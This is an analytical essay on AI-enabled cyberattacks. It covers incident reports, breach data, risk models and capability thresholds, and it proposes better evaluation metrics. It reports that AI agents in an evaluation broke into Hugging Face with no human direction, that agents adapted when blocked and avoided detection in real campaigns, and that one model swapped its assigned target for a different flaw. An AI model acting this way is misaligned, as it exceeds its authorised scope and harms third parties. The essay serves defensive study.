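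The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 downstream organizations.

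ARTEX works with many language models, but the FBI reports that inexpensive Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, dominate on the attackers' systems that investigators have examined. These models are far from the most capable available. Attackers apparently found them cheap and good enough, and found that they would help with anything described as a security test. Some attackers would presumably pay for stronger models if those had no safeguards, so the choice doesn't only reflect how much ability an attack requires.

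Agents can also recover from setbacks much better than the FortiGate attacker did. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a China-linked group. In 11 days in October, one operator directed agents against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The agents shared what they learned, changed approach when blocked, and avoided machines with endpoint protection. Far fewer organizations may have been breached than were attacked.

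In one of these intrusions, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 28 times the 50 million AISI allowed for each attempt at its puzzles. Much of this was probably the same text read repeatedly, and the model was cheap. But a laboratory test with AISI's limit would have stopped long before this attacker did.

Skilled groups seem to use ARTEX mainly to save time. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon, that used it to speed up their usual reconnaissance, password attacks and attacks on web applications. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work at Google's cloud security company Wiz, report explosive growth in successful attacks by agents but describe the attacks as noisy. Noise is less likely to stop an attack that takes three hours if nobody reads the alerts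 until morning.

Google and Anthropic have given different accounts of how independent these agents are. In September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against a real target. The same month, Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. The companies probably define autonomy differently, since people still picked the targets and reviewed the results in Anthropic's cases.

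An attack that uses AI may need little human time. Google found that one criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. The operation compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

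### The break-in at Hugging Face

In one of the largest sustained efforts, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no attacker directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on July 11. The agents assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. Pass@k can understate what many cooperating agents would achieve, because it is based on independent attempts that each start from nothing. Few criminals could afford an effort of this size, and one of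 the models involved was an unusually persistent one that OpenAI had not released. METR's figures are approximate because its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyze very long records.

### Which attacks become public

Careless attackers are easier to catch. Amazon could describe the FortiGate campaign in detail because the attacker had stored plans, passwords and victims' data without encryption on an open server. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the thefts. McCarthy and Ramati could follow one attack from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

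If careless attackers are easier to discover, incident reports can badly overstate how common carelessness is. Suppose there are 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones, and investigators discover 20% of the careless and 2% of the careful. They will know of 20 careless attackers and two careful ones, so about 91% of known attackers will be careless, compared with half of all attackers. If careful attackers also work more patiently or use harder exploits, incident reports will make patience and technical ability look less important than they are.

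AI companies also cannot monitor a downloaded model running on an attacker's computers, only accounts on their own services. Many of the most detailed reports therefore come from Anthropic and Google, but attackers who use ARTEX seem to prefer DeepSeek.

Publishers' choices may have the opposite effect, making sophisticated attacks too prominent among those they report. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Such a selection would almost certainly include two students with a collection of zero-days but probably leave out an ordinary criminal who used a chatbot to fix a script. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of carelessness, which makes simple attacks too prominent among those that investigators discover. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell security products, and alarming incidents help to sell them.

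Reports of attacks that used AI rarely cover failures. One exception is a China-linked group that used Google's Gemini to design an automated attack framework but, according to SiliconANGLE, got no further than trying to build it. There may be hundreds of similar failures that nobody reported.

Reliability is almost impossible to calculate without data on failures. The closest figure to a success rate in these reports is for the activist, who entered at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. But the 42 are only the targets that Anthropic could track, the activist may have tried each of them many times, and Anthropic interrupted the campaign. The figure therefore can't be compared with a model's success rate on a simulated network, where every attempt is counted and has a fixed budget.

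Attacks made without AI are also getting harder to find, so there are fewer to compare these with. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says we can now assume that every attacker uses AI "in some capacity". If so, finding AI-written code on a criminal's server is very weak evidence of whether the attack would have failed without AI.

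Larger collections, such as breach statistics or the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI that Google DeepMind drew on, are less hand-picked but give far less detail about each attack. AI companies could help by publishing, alongside their case studies, how many operations they disrupted in a given period, how many organizations each operation attacked, and how many of those it got into.

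## What breach statistics say about ordinary attacks

Reports on single incidents can't show which kinds of attack are common, so we need large datasets that cover all breaches, whether or not they involved AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools records from almost 100 contributors and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations in 2025. If most harm comes from mundane weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software, these data should show it.

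### How breaches begin

The table shows how attackers first got in, in cases where investigators could tell. Verizon's figures cover 19,905 breaches and leave out employees' mistakes and misuse of their own access.

| Entry route | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 31%, up from 20% | 32%, the most common route for the sixth year |
| Stolen credentials (passwords and other login details) | 13%, down from 22% | 9%, down from 16% |
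| Phishing | 16%, unchanged | 6% (email only), down from 14% |
| Live deception, such as a phone call to a help desk | 6%, about the same | 11% (voice phishing only), up from earlier years |

Verizon's figure for credentials fell partly because Verizon began to count live deception, which it calls pretexting, as a separate route. Under the old method the figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use credentials after they get in, and Verizon found credential abuse in 39% of breaches at some stage.

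The jump in exploited flaws may also be partly due to a change in how Verizon collects data. It now collects more data in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, and one campaign that exploits a single flaw can add many breaches to the total.

The two reports give similar figures for exploited flaws but different ones for phishing, partly because they sample different victims. Verizon combines records from incident-response firms, law enforcement, insurers and public sources. Mandiant counts only targeted attacks that its own staff investigated. Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, and Verizon acknowledges that its data may overrepresent ransomware because ransomware samples are so plentiful. Mandiant also separately counts attackers who used a foothold that another group had set up. These cases make up 10% of its total, and some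 of the footholds may have begun with a phishing email.

That share was 30% among ransomware cases, twice as high as in 2024. A summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, also called *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), reports that the median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An attacker who can only break in can therefore still contribute to a great deal of harm, which a test that credits only complete attacks would miss.

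We can also infer little about what happens after a break-in from how the attacker got in. In Mandiant's cases, the median ransomware attack went undiscovered for nine days and the median spying operation for 122. A spy may get in through the same unpatched firewall as a criminal but needs to be much better at keeping access.

### Known flaws and zero-days

The figures for exploited software flaws combine zero-days with flaws that the software's maker fixed long ago. An attacker may be able to exploit an old flaw by downloading someone else's code, so an attack counted in these figures did not necessarily take expert skill.

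Verizon measured how quickly more than 13,000 organizations patch flaws that attackers are known to have used, as cataloged by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In 2025 organizations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on some machines but not on others. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

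Defenders may have been working as hard as before but with more to fix. The median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11. In a separate data set of more than a billion records, organizations fixed 30% more instances of these flaws before CISA listed them than in 2024, but the share they fixed that early fell from 17% to 12%. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open a week after detection. Verizon suggests this may be close to a limit on how fast organizations can patch.

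Attackers keep trying to exploit old flaws. Verizon examined 991 cataloged flaws that attackers had tried to exploit in the previous 12 months. For nearly half of them, sensors detected attempts on an average of 96% of days, and about 80% of that group had been public for at least two years. The figures don't show how many attempts succeeded, but automated attempts take so little effort that a few successes could make them worthwhile.

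Zero-days are much rarer. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They linked nine of the 90 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. Companies that sell spyware to governments accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups did. The count includes only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed.

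A single zero-day can produce many victims, so comparing nine criminal zero-days with 22,000 breaches can understate their importance. In August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, criminals began exploiting a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their finances and operations. They later sent extortion emails to executives at many organizations. Malware from this campaign appeared in about 3% of Mandiant's investigations that year, more than any other malware family.

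The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were probably all zero-days at first. At least four groups exploited one of them, in SAP's business software, before SAP released a patch, and another six did so afterwards. Attackers often exploit the same flaw first as a zero-day and later as a known flaw that some organizations haven't patched. The later attackers don't need the skill it took to find the flaw.

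Kutscher reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw was about minus seven days in 2025, so attackers started a week before the patch on average. He concludes that exploitation before a patch is routine. However, a few flaws exploited months early can make the mean negative even if attackers exploited most of the others after the patch. Verizon cites an analysis that found attackers had exploited 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalog before public disclosure. If that is right, they exploited most of the others only after defenders had some warning. Faster patching would still prevent many break-ins, though not the earliest ones.

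### A few incidents hold most of the losses

The statistics so far count each breach equally, whether it disrupted a clinic for a morning or shut down a car factory. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) measures losses instead, using about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims from January 2019 to October 2025. About 38,000 of these claims had recorded losses. Half of those losses were above $83,000, a tenth above $920,000, and one in 40 above $5 million.

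Verizon deliberately withholds the average but says it has seven figures, so it is at least $1 million. That is enough to calculate a minimum for how concentrated the losses are. Suppose there are 100 claims with the same distribution:

- With an average of $1 million, they would total $100 million.
- The smallest 50 would cost at most $83,000 each, or $4 million in all.
- The next 40 would cost at most $920,000 each, or $37 million in all.
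- The largest ten would therefore account for at least $59 million.

The top 10% of claims account for at least 59% of the losses, and probably much more, because most of the other claims must be well below the maximum for their group. Verizon also leaves out claims with no payout, about 45% of the total. Including these small incidents would make losses look even more concentrated.

Insurance data understate the largest losses too, since policies have limits and exclude some kinds of damage. The *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* from Cyentia, a firm that analyzes cyber risk, puts the median loss much higher, at almost $3 million. It uses public records, which are less likely to include small incidents. The two medians describe different groups of incidents, so both may be right.

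Losses are concentrated partly because the factors that make an incident expensive, such as the daily loss and the length of the outage, multiply together. A dental clinic that loses $5,000 a day for two days loses $10,000. A manufacturer that loses $5 million a day for 20 days loses $100 million. Its daily loss is 1,000 times as large and its outage ten times as long, so its total loss is 10,000 times as large. Large companies are also more likely to suffer an incident. According to Cyentia's *IRIS 2025*, the full report of the 2025 study, the rate of incidents among the largest corporations is 620 times the rate among smaller businesses.

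Shared suppliers can multiply the damage further. In the insurance data, software supply chain incidents made up only 2% of claims, but their median loss was about $253,000, and one in 40 of them cost more than $100 million. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that spread beyond one organization. The median event cost $90 million and affected 31 other organizations.

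In the earlier example with 1,000 targets, a few breaches caused most of the damage, and peak difficulty mattered most only because the valuable targets were also the hardened ones. Real losses are also concentrated in a few breaches, but those breaches are not always the difficult ones. Stolen and misused credentials appeared repeatedly in Cyentia's 50 large incidents. Verizon likewise found that basic failures, such as accounts protected only by a password, led to many of the best-known cloud breaches of 2025. An attacker can do enormous damage by using an ordinary technique against the right supplier.

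Skilled attackers also cause large losses. A summary of Cyentia's 2021 *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* attributes more than $10 billion of the losses to attackers with links to governments.

Money is also an incomplete measure of harm. According to Verizon, the worst 2.5% of claims cost businesses with revenue under $25 million more than 7% of their annual revenue, compared with no more than 2% for larger companies. Total dollar losses mostly reflect what happened to big companies, and would hardly change if an attack permanently closed a clinic.

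### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks in 2017 show how a sophisticated exploit can combine with many ordinary weaknesses. Both used EternalBlue, a Windows file-sharing exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to have developed. Microsoft released a patch in March. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so anyone could use it.

On May 12, 2017, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier for the flaw WannaCry exploited. That is longer than the median of 43 days that organizations took to fix known exploited flaws in 2025, but a worm can still spread among the machines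 that remain unpatched.

WannaCry's creators were not especially competent. They left in a mechanism that let a security researcher stop the worm by registering a web address, and they earned very little in ransom. They probably could not have written EternalBlue, but they didn't need to because it was already available.

NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers, whom several Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread within networks using EternalBlue and passwords copied from the memory of infected machines. With those passwords, it could spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones. NotPetya crippled multinational companies, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

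We can write the number of computers that a worm infects through an exploit as

infections = computers reached × share unpatched × chance that the exploit works.

If a worm reaches 10 million computers, 5% of them are unpatched, and the exploit works 80% of the time, the worm infects 400,000. With no exploit or no unpatched computers, it infects none. Halving the share of unpatched computers would at least halve infections, and could reduce them further because a worm spreads more slowly when it has infected fewer machines.

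Neither a peak score nor a measure of breadth would have predicted these outbreaks. The NSA had the peak ability, apparently for years, without causing damage on this scale. WannaCry's creators had a way to reach a huge number of computers but needed someone else's exploit, which they could use once it was published. An AI model that could both write such an exploit and run the attack would make a leak unnecessary.

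### Data from attackers with limited time

An attack appears in breach statistics only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and the information reached whoever was counting. The figures therefore can't show how often attacks succeed. A 31% share for exploited flaws doesn't mean that 31% of attempts to exploit a flaw work, or that an organization has a 31% chance of being attacked this way.

The attackers behind these figures also had to economize on human labor. Suppose a criminal can break into a company by spending $50 on guessing passwords or $5,000 on finding new flaws. Nearly all the break-ins will start with a password. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws to $20, new flaws may become the usual route, even if no company's defenses have changed. Simple attacks therefore dominate today partly because they are cheaper. The FortiGate attacker moved on whenever a target proved difficult,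 but might have had less reason to do so if trying harder had cost almost nothing.

Verizon reports that the chance of attackers returning to a known flaw falls by about half when they have left it alone for 30 days, halves again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. It suggests that attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits at once, and warns that AI could undermine this assumption. If agents could keep hundreds of old exploits working, a flaw that attackers had ignored for a year would no longer be safe to leave unpatched.

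Early evidence suggests that AI is widening the use of familiar attack methods. Verizon used data from Anthropic to examine 793 malicious users of Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Less than 2.5% of the techniques observed were rare, meaning at most one known hacking tool used them.

Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting in that these users asked about, but the share of breaches that began with phishing barely changed. Verizon thinks AI may not have made phishing more successful against organizations. We can't tell from the shares alone, because they would also stay the same if AI had increased every kind of break-in by the same proportion. We would also need the total number of attacks and breaches, which nobody has.

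Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Both annual reports cover a period before the most capable models of 2026 existed. Google believes criminals have since developed a zero-day exploit with AI, but even that exploit required a valid password, so an attack using it would also have depended on an ordinary weakness.

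## Risk models and safety thresholds

A developer has to decide how to release a new model before anyone has used it in an attack, so it can't rely on data from past breaches alone and must estimate likely harm from test results. Google DeepMind and the nonprofit SaferAI have both tried to work out explicitly how test results relate to harm. Most leading developers use a simpler rule that requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

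### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make the expensive stages cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation, for which statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods. Their basket contains seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
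- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which slips code into a web page that other people will open
- zero-day attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues chose them based on the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI and on other incident data, favoring attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

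To find which stages took the most resources, ten security experts at Google estimated the work and money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The attacks included WannaCry, NotPetya and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (out of 13) |
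|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These figures suggest that AI can save an attacker more by modestly cutting the cost of every stage than by eliminating the cost of one. If an attack's costs matched these average shares exactly, making weaponization free would allow about 1.6 times as many attacks on the same budget, while halving the cost of every stage would allow twice as many. This comparison doesn't apply to an attacker who can't do the weaponization at all, because savings at other stages don't help until a person or tool makes it possible.

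Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 attacks for their extreme impact, so the shares may be very different for a gang that extorts dental clinics with malware it bought.

For each bottleneck, the framework recommends measuring how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task across many targets. These measures are close to what critics of peak scores want. But the published results consist of solve rates and a chart of possible savings, with no figures for time or repetition across targets.

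Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including both of the simplest but only four of the 28 medium ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). It often made simple syntax errors or invented command options. It also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach. The agent could issue only 30 commands per challenge, compared with Beam's 1,000, so it had little room to recover from these problems.

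Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. The solve rates support the conclusion about breakthroughs. The test didn't measure speed or scale, so the claim about them depends more on the records of how attackers were using AI.

### SaferAI's risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and estimate harm in dollars. They started from Google DeepMind's list of attack types but found it incomplete because some types, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. Each of their nine models therefore covers a whole scenario, with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to spies working for a powerful state. The scenario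 closest to the dental example is ransomware against small businesses.

Every model has the same basic form:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten small businesses a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the loss would rise to about $51 million, so modest increases in several factors can add as much to the loss as a large increase in one. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts guessed twice the true value for every factor, their estimate of the loss would be 16 times the true value.

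The chance of success is itself the product of the attacker's chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting in, moving between machines and locking files. The formula therefore includes scale, reliability and most stages of an attack, but the test results supply very few of its inputs.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| The hardest benchmark task the AI can complete | Tests on Cybench and BountyBench |
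| The four factors without AI | Incident data and case studies, with a security expert's review |
| How AI changes the factors for ransomware against small businesses | Nine security experts |
| How AI changes the factors in the other eight scenarios | AI-simulated experts, with one security expert's review |

BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from bug-bounty programs. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, so that the hardest task a model completes could represent its overall ability. They also assume that a model which can complete one task can complete every easier one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Beam both failed easy challenges while solving hard ones, which contradicts that assumption. A risk model built this way has the same problem as peak scores, because experts have to guess reliability and scale from the hardest task an AI model completes.

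The estimates are difficult to make. For example, an expert might have to estimate how many more gangs would attack small businesses if an AI system could solve a particular cryptography puzzle. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, apparently without taking the test result into account.

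To cover the other scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security experts. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with human experts on ransomware against small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to raise the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

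With the AI available in late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The models also predicted that more gangs would attack small businesses but that the number attacking large ones would change little. This is only weak evidence that AI mainly adds breadth, because most of these numbers came from a language model. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

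The risk models are more useful for showing which measurements are missing. In an earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), SaferAI hoped that evaluations and uplift studies would gradually replace expert judgment. A trial like RAND's could measure the change in the chance of success directly, although RAND's first results were too imprecise to narrow the estimate much.

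### What OpenAI's threshold requires

A safety threshold ties a developer's duties to a model's capability rather than to an estimate of harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Fortune (2026) also quotes a commitment to "halt further development" at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework is voluntary, though Fortune reports that EU law requires leading developers to adopt some policy of this kind.

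A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two clauses, one about exploits and one about complete attacks. The table breaks down the wording of both clauses as it appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Clause | Wording | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Peak ability |
| Exploits | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Peak ability and scale |
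| Exploits | "without human intervention" | Autonomy |
| Attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Peak ability, with breadth across attack stages |
| Attacks | "given only a high level desired goal" | Autonomy |

Neither clause sets a success rate, a budget or a time limit, so a model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts might qualify. Counting a single success is reasonable for exploits, because an attacker can save a working exploit and use it again. It is harder to justify for complete attacks, where a failure can alert the defenders.

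Without numbers, it can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming Astra model, and on September 1 it said that Astra had reached that level. The framework's wording may change. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August.

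The framework focuses on severe harm and barely covers everyday crime. When OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards, it considered three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, it assessed whether Astra would make it easier to develop reliable exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. Reliability and persistence therefore influence OpenAI's safeguards, though the threshold doesn't mention them. But a cheap model that helped gangs extort thousands of small businesses could do great damage without meeting either clause.

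### The evidence for Astra's rating

By the time OpenAI tested Astra, models had become so good at its internal CTF challenges that the company retired those challenges. It relied instead on harder benchmarks, expert-supervised tests and an outside evaluation by Irregular.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earned full credit, so the score is close to a measure of peak performance. OpenAI suspected that the training data had inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two zero-days during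 the test.

The supervised tests are stronger evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. It could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts realized the browser version they had tested lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found new flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

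Other tests covered more targets. Astra broke into 10 of 22 isolated test systems, nearly all of them through zero-days, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven Elite challenges.

These results are good evidence of peak ability and autonomy, and the browser test is also good evidence of persistence. They are weaker evidence for the word "many" in the threshold. OpenAI describes supervised successes against only two hardened products and gives no success rate, and Irregular's broader tests found no success against fully hardened targets. The rating therefore involved a judgment about how far a few successes would generalize.

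AISI's later Zero Energy results supported that judgment for complete attacks, but AISI published them in December, three months after the release. A developer that waited for such evidence before strengthening its safeguards would have acted too late.

### How much warning a peak gives

Evaluators who report peaks can therefore argue that a peak is meant as a warning. OpenAI used test results as a warning before Astra. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In December OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. These scores were success rates on a set of challenges, not peaks, but they gave the company about two months' notice.

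Everyone else needs notice too, because similar abilities eventually appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the models. Some developers also add few safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before such abilities spread "a defender's window".

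AISI estimates the length of that window in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI gives an October 2026 estimate for cyber in *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|
| AISI: models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
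| Epoch AI: cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI: general ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

If open-weight models keep lagging in cyber capability by as much as Epoch AI reports, one will match GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027. One recent result fits this pace. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, and in late October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had done something similar for about $1,000 per exploit. The tests differed in that GLM 5.3 worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

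The window may be longer for long attacks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated networks than on short tasks, as one would expect if open-weight models lagged more in persistence than in technical skill. But AISI used only a few networks, and it can't tell whether the model stalled because a step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long effort. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

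Six or seven months of warning is useful for some defenses. It is more than four times the 43-day median for completely fixing a flaw that attackers are known to use, though extra warning won't help organizations that leave such flaws open. Attackers also don't always have to wait, since the criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports used closed models despite their safeguards.

A peak score also gives early warning only if models succeed occasionally before they succeed reliably, as they did on Irregular's long scenarios. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor never failed a completed run, so a peak score would have given no more notice than an average. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording how far each failed attempt got, as AISI does when it counts completed steps.

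### What a warning leaves out

Even a perfect warning about next year would not measure the harm a model can do now. Murray and colleagues call capability tests "an imperfect proxy" for risk, and the tests can overstate or understate it. A model may reach a new peak that no attacker can yet afford or use, while older, cheaper models may be causing most of the damage. In the attacks with ARTEX, for example, investigators mostly found inexpensive Chinese models.

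Peak scores don't measure cost, which can differ widely between models that solve the same tasks. In AISI's figures for tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a 45th as much. DeepSeek V4-Pro set no record for difficulty, but its lower price could matter more than a new record to a gang that wants to attack thousands of clinics.

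Developers and defenders also use the results to make different decisions. A company that makes booking software for clinics would want to know early that AI can find new flaws in such software, so that it can look for them first. A clinic deciding whether to spend its budget on better backups or better passwords would learn more from how, and how often, current models break into ordinary small networks.

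### Better ways to report results

Evaluators could serve both purposes by continuing to report the hardest task solved, labeled as a warning, and adding five kinds of result.

1. **Success by difficulty tier.** AISI's set of 70 short tasks has 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. A model that solved everything except the expert tasks would score 89%. One that solved all the expert tasks but failed ten of the simplest would score 86%. For each tier, evaluators should give the average success rate and the shares of tasks the model solved at least once and every time.

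2. **Repeated runs.** A report should state how many times the model attempted each task, especially the tasks that determine its safety rating. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time on one task, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 29 runs would cost about $4,900, which is a small expense for a company that is deciding whether to release a leading model.

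3. **Cost per success.** Testers should report this together with the token budget and, as Irregular recommends, the amount spent on tasks the model never solved. Where people choose targets or check results, their hours belong in the report too.

4. **Performance across ordinary targets.** A tester could build 100 different networks modeled on clinics, schools and small manufacturers, and let the agent attack each one once. This would estimate the success rate on that kind of target to within about ten percentage points. Some networks should have no practical way in, so that the agent has to decide when to give up. A few should belong to suppliers with access to many customers.

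5. **Results under active defense.** Testers should run the same attack with and without defenders, and report the attacker's success, the time until detection and any services the defenders disrupted. Where a live defender is too expensive, they can at least record when the agent first sets off an alert. If half of all runs finish before any alert and the rest trigger one in the first hour, readers can estimate what would happen at a company that responds in 20 minutes and at one that responds the next morning.

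Developers could also put numbers in their thresholds. OpenAI's clause about exploits does not need a success rate, since one success may be enough to cause widespread harm. The clause about complete attacks could specify, for example, success in at least one attempt in ten against several different hardened networks, within a stated budget. A single success could still require the developer to start preparing safeguards, to preserve early warning. OpenAI began such preparations in August, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical.
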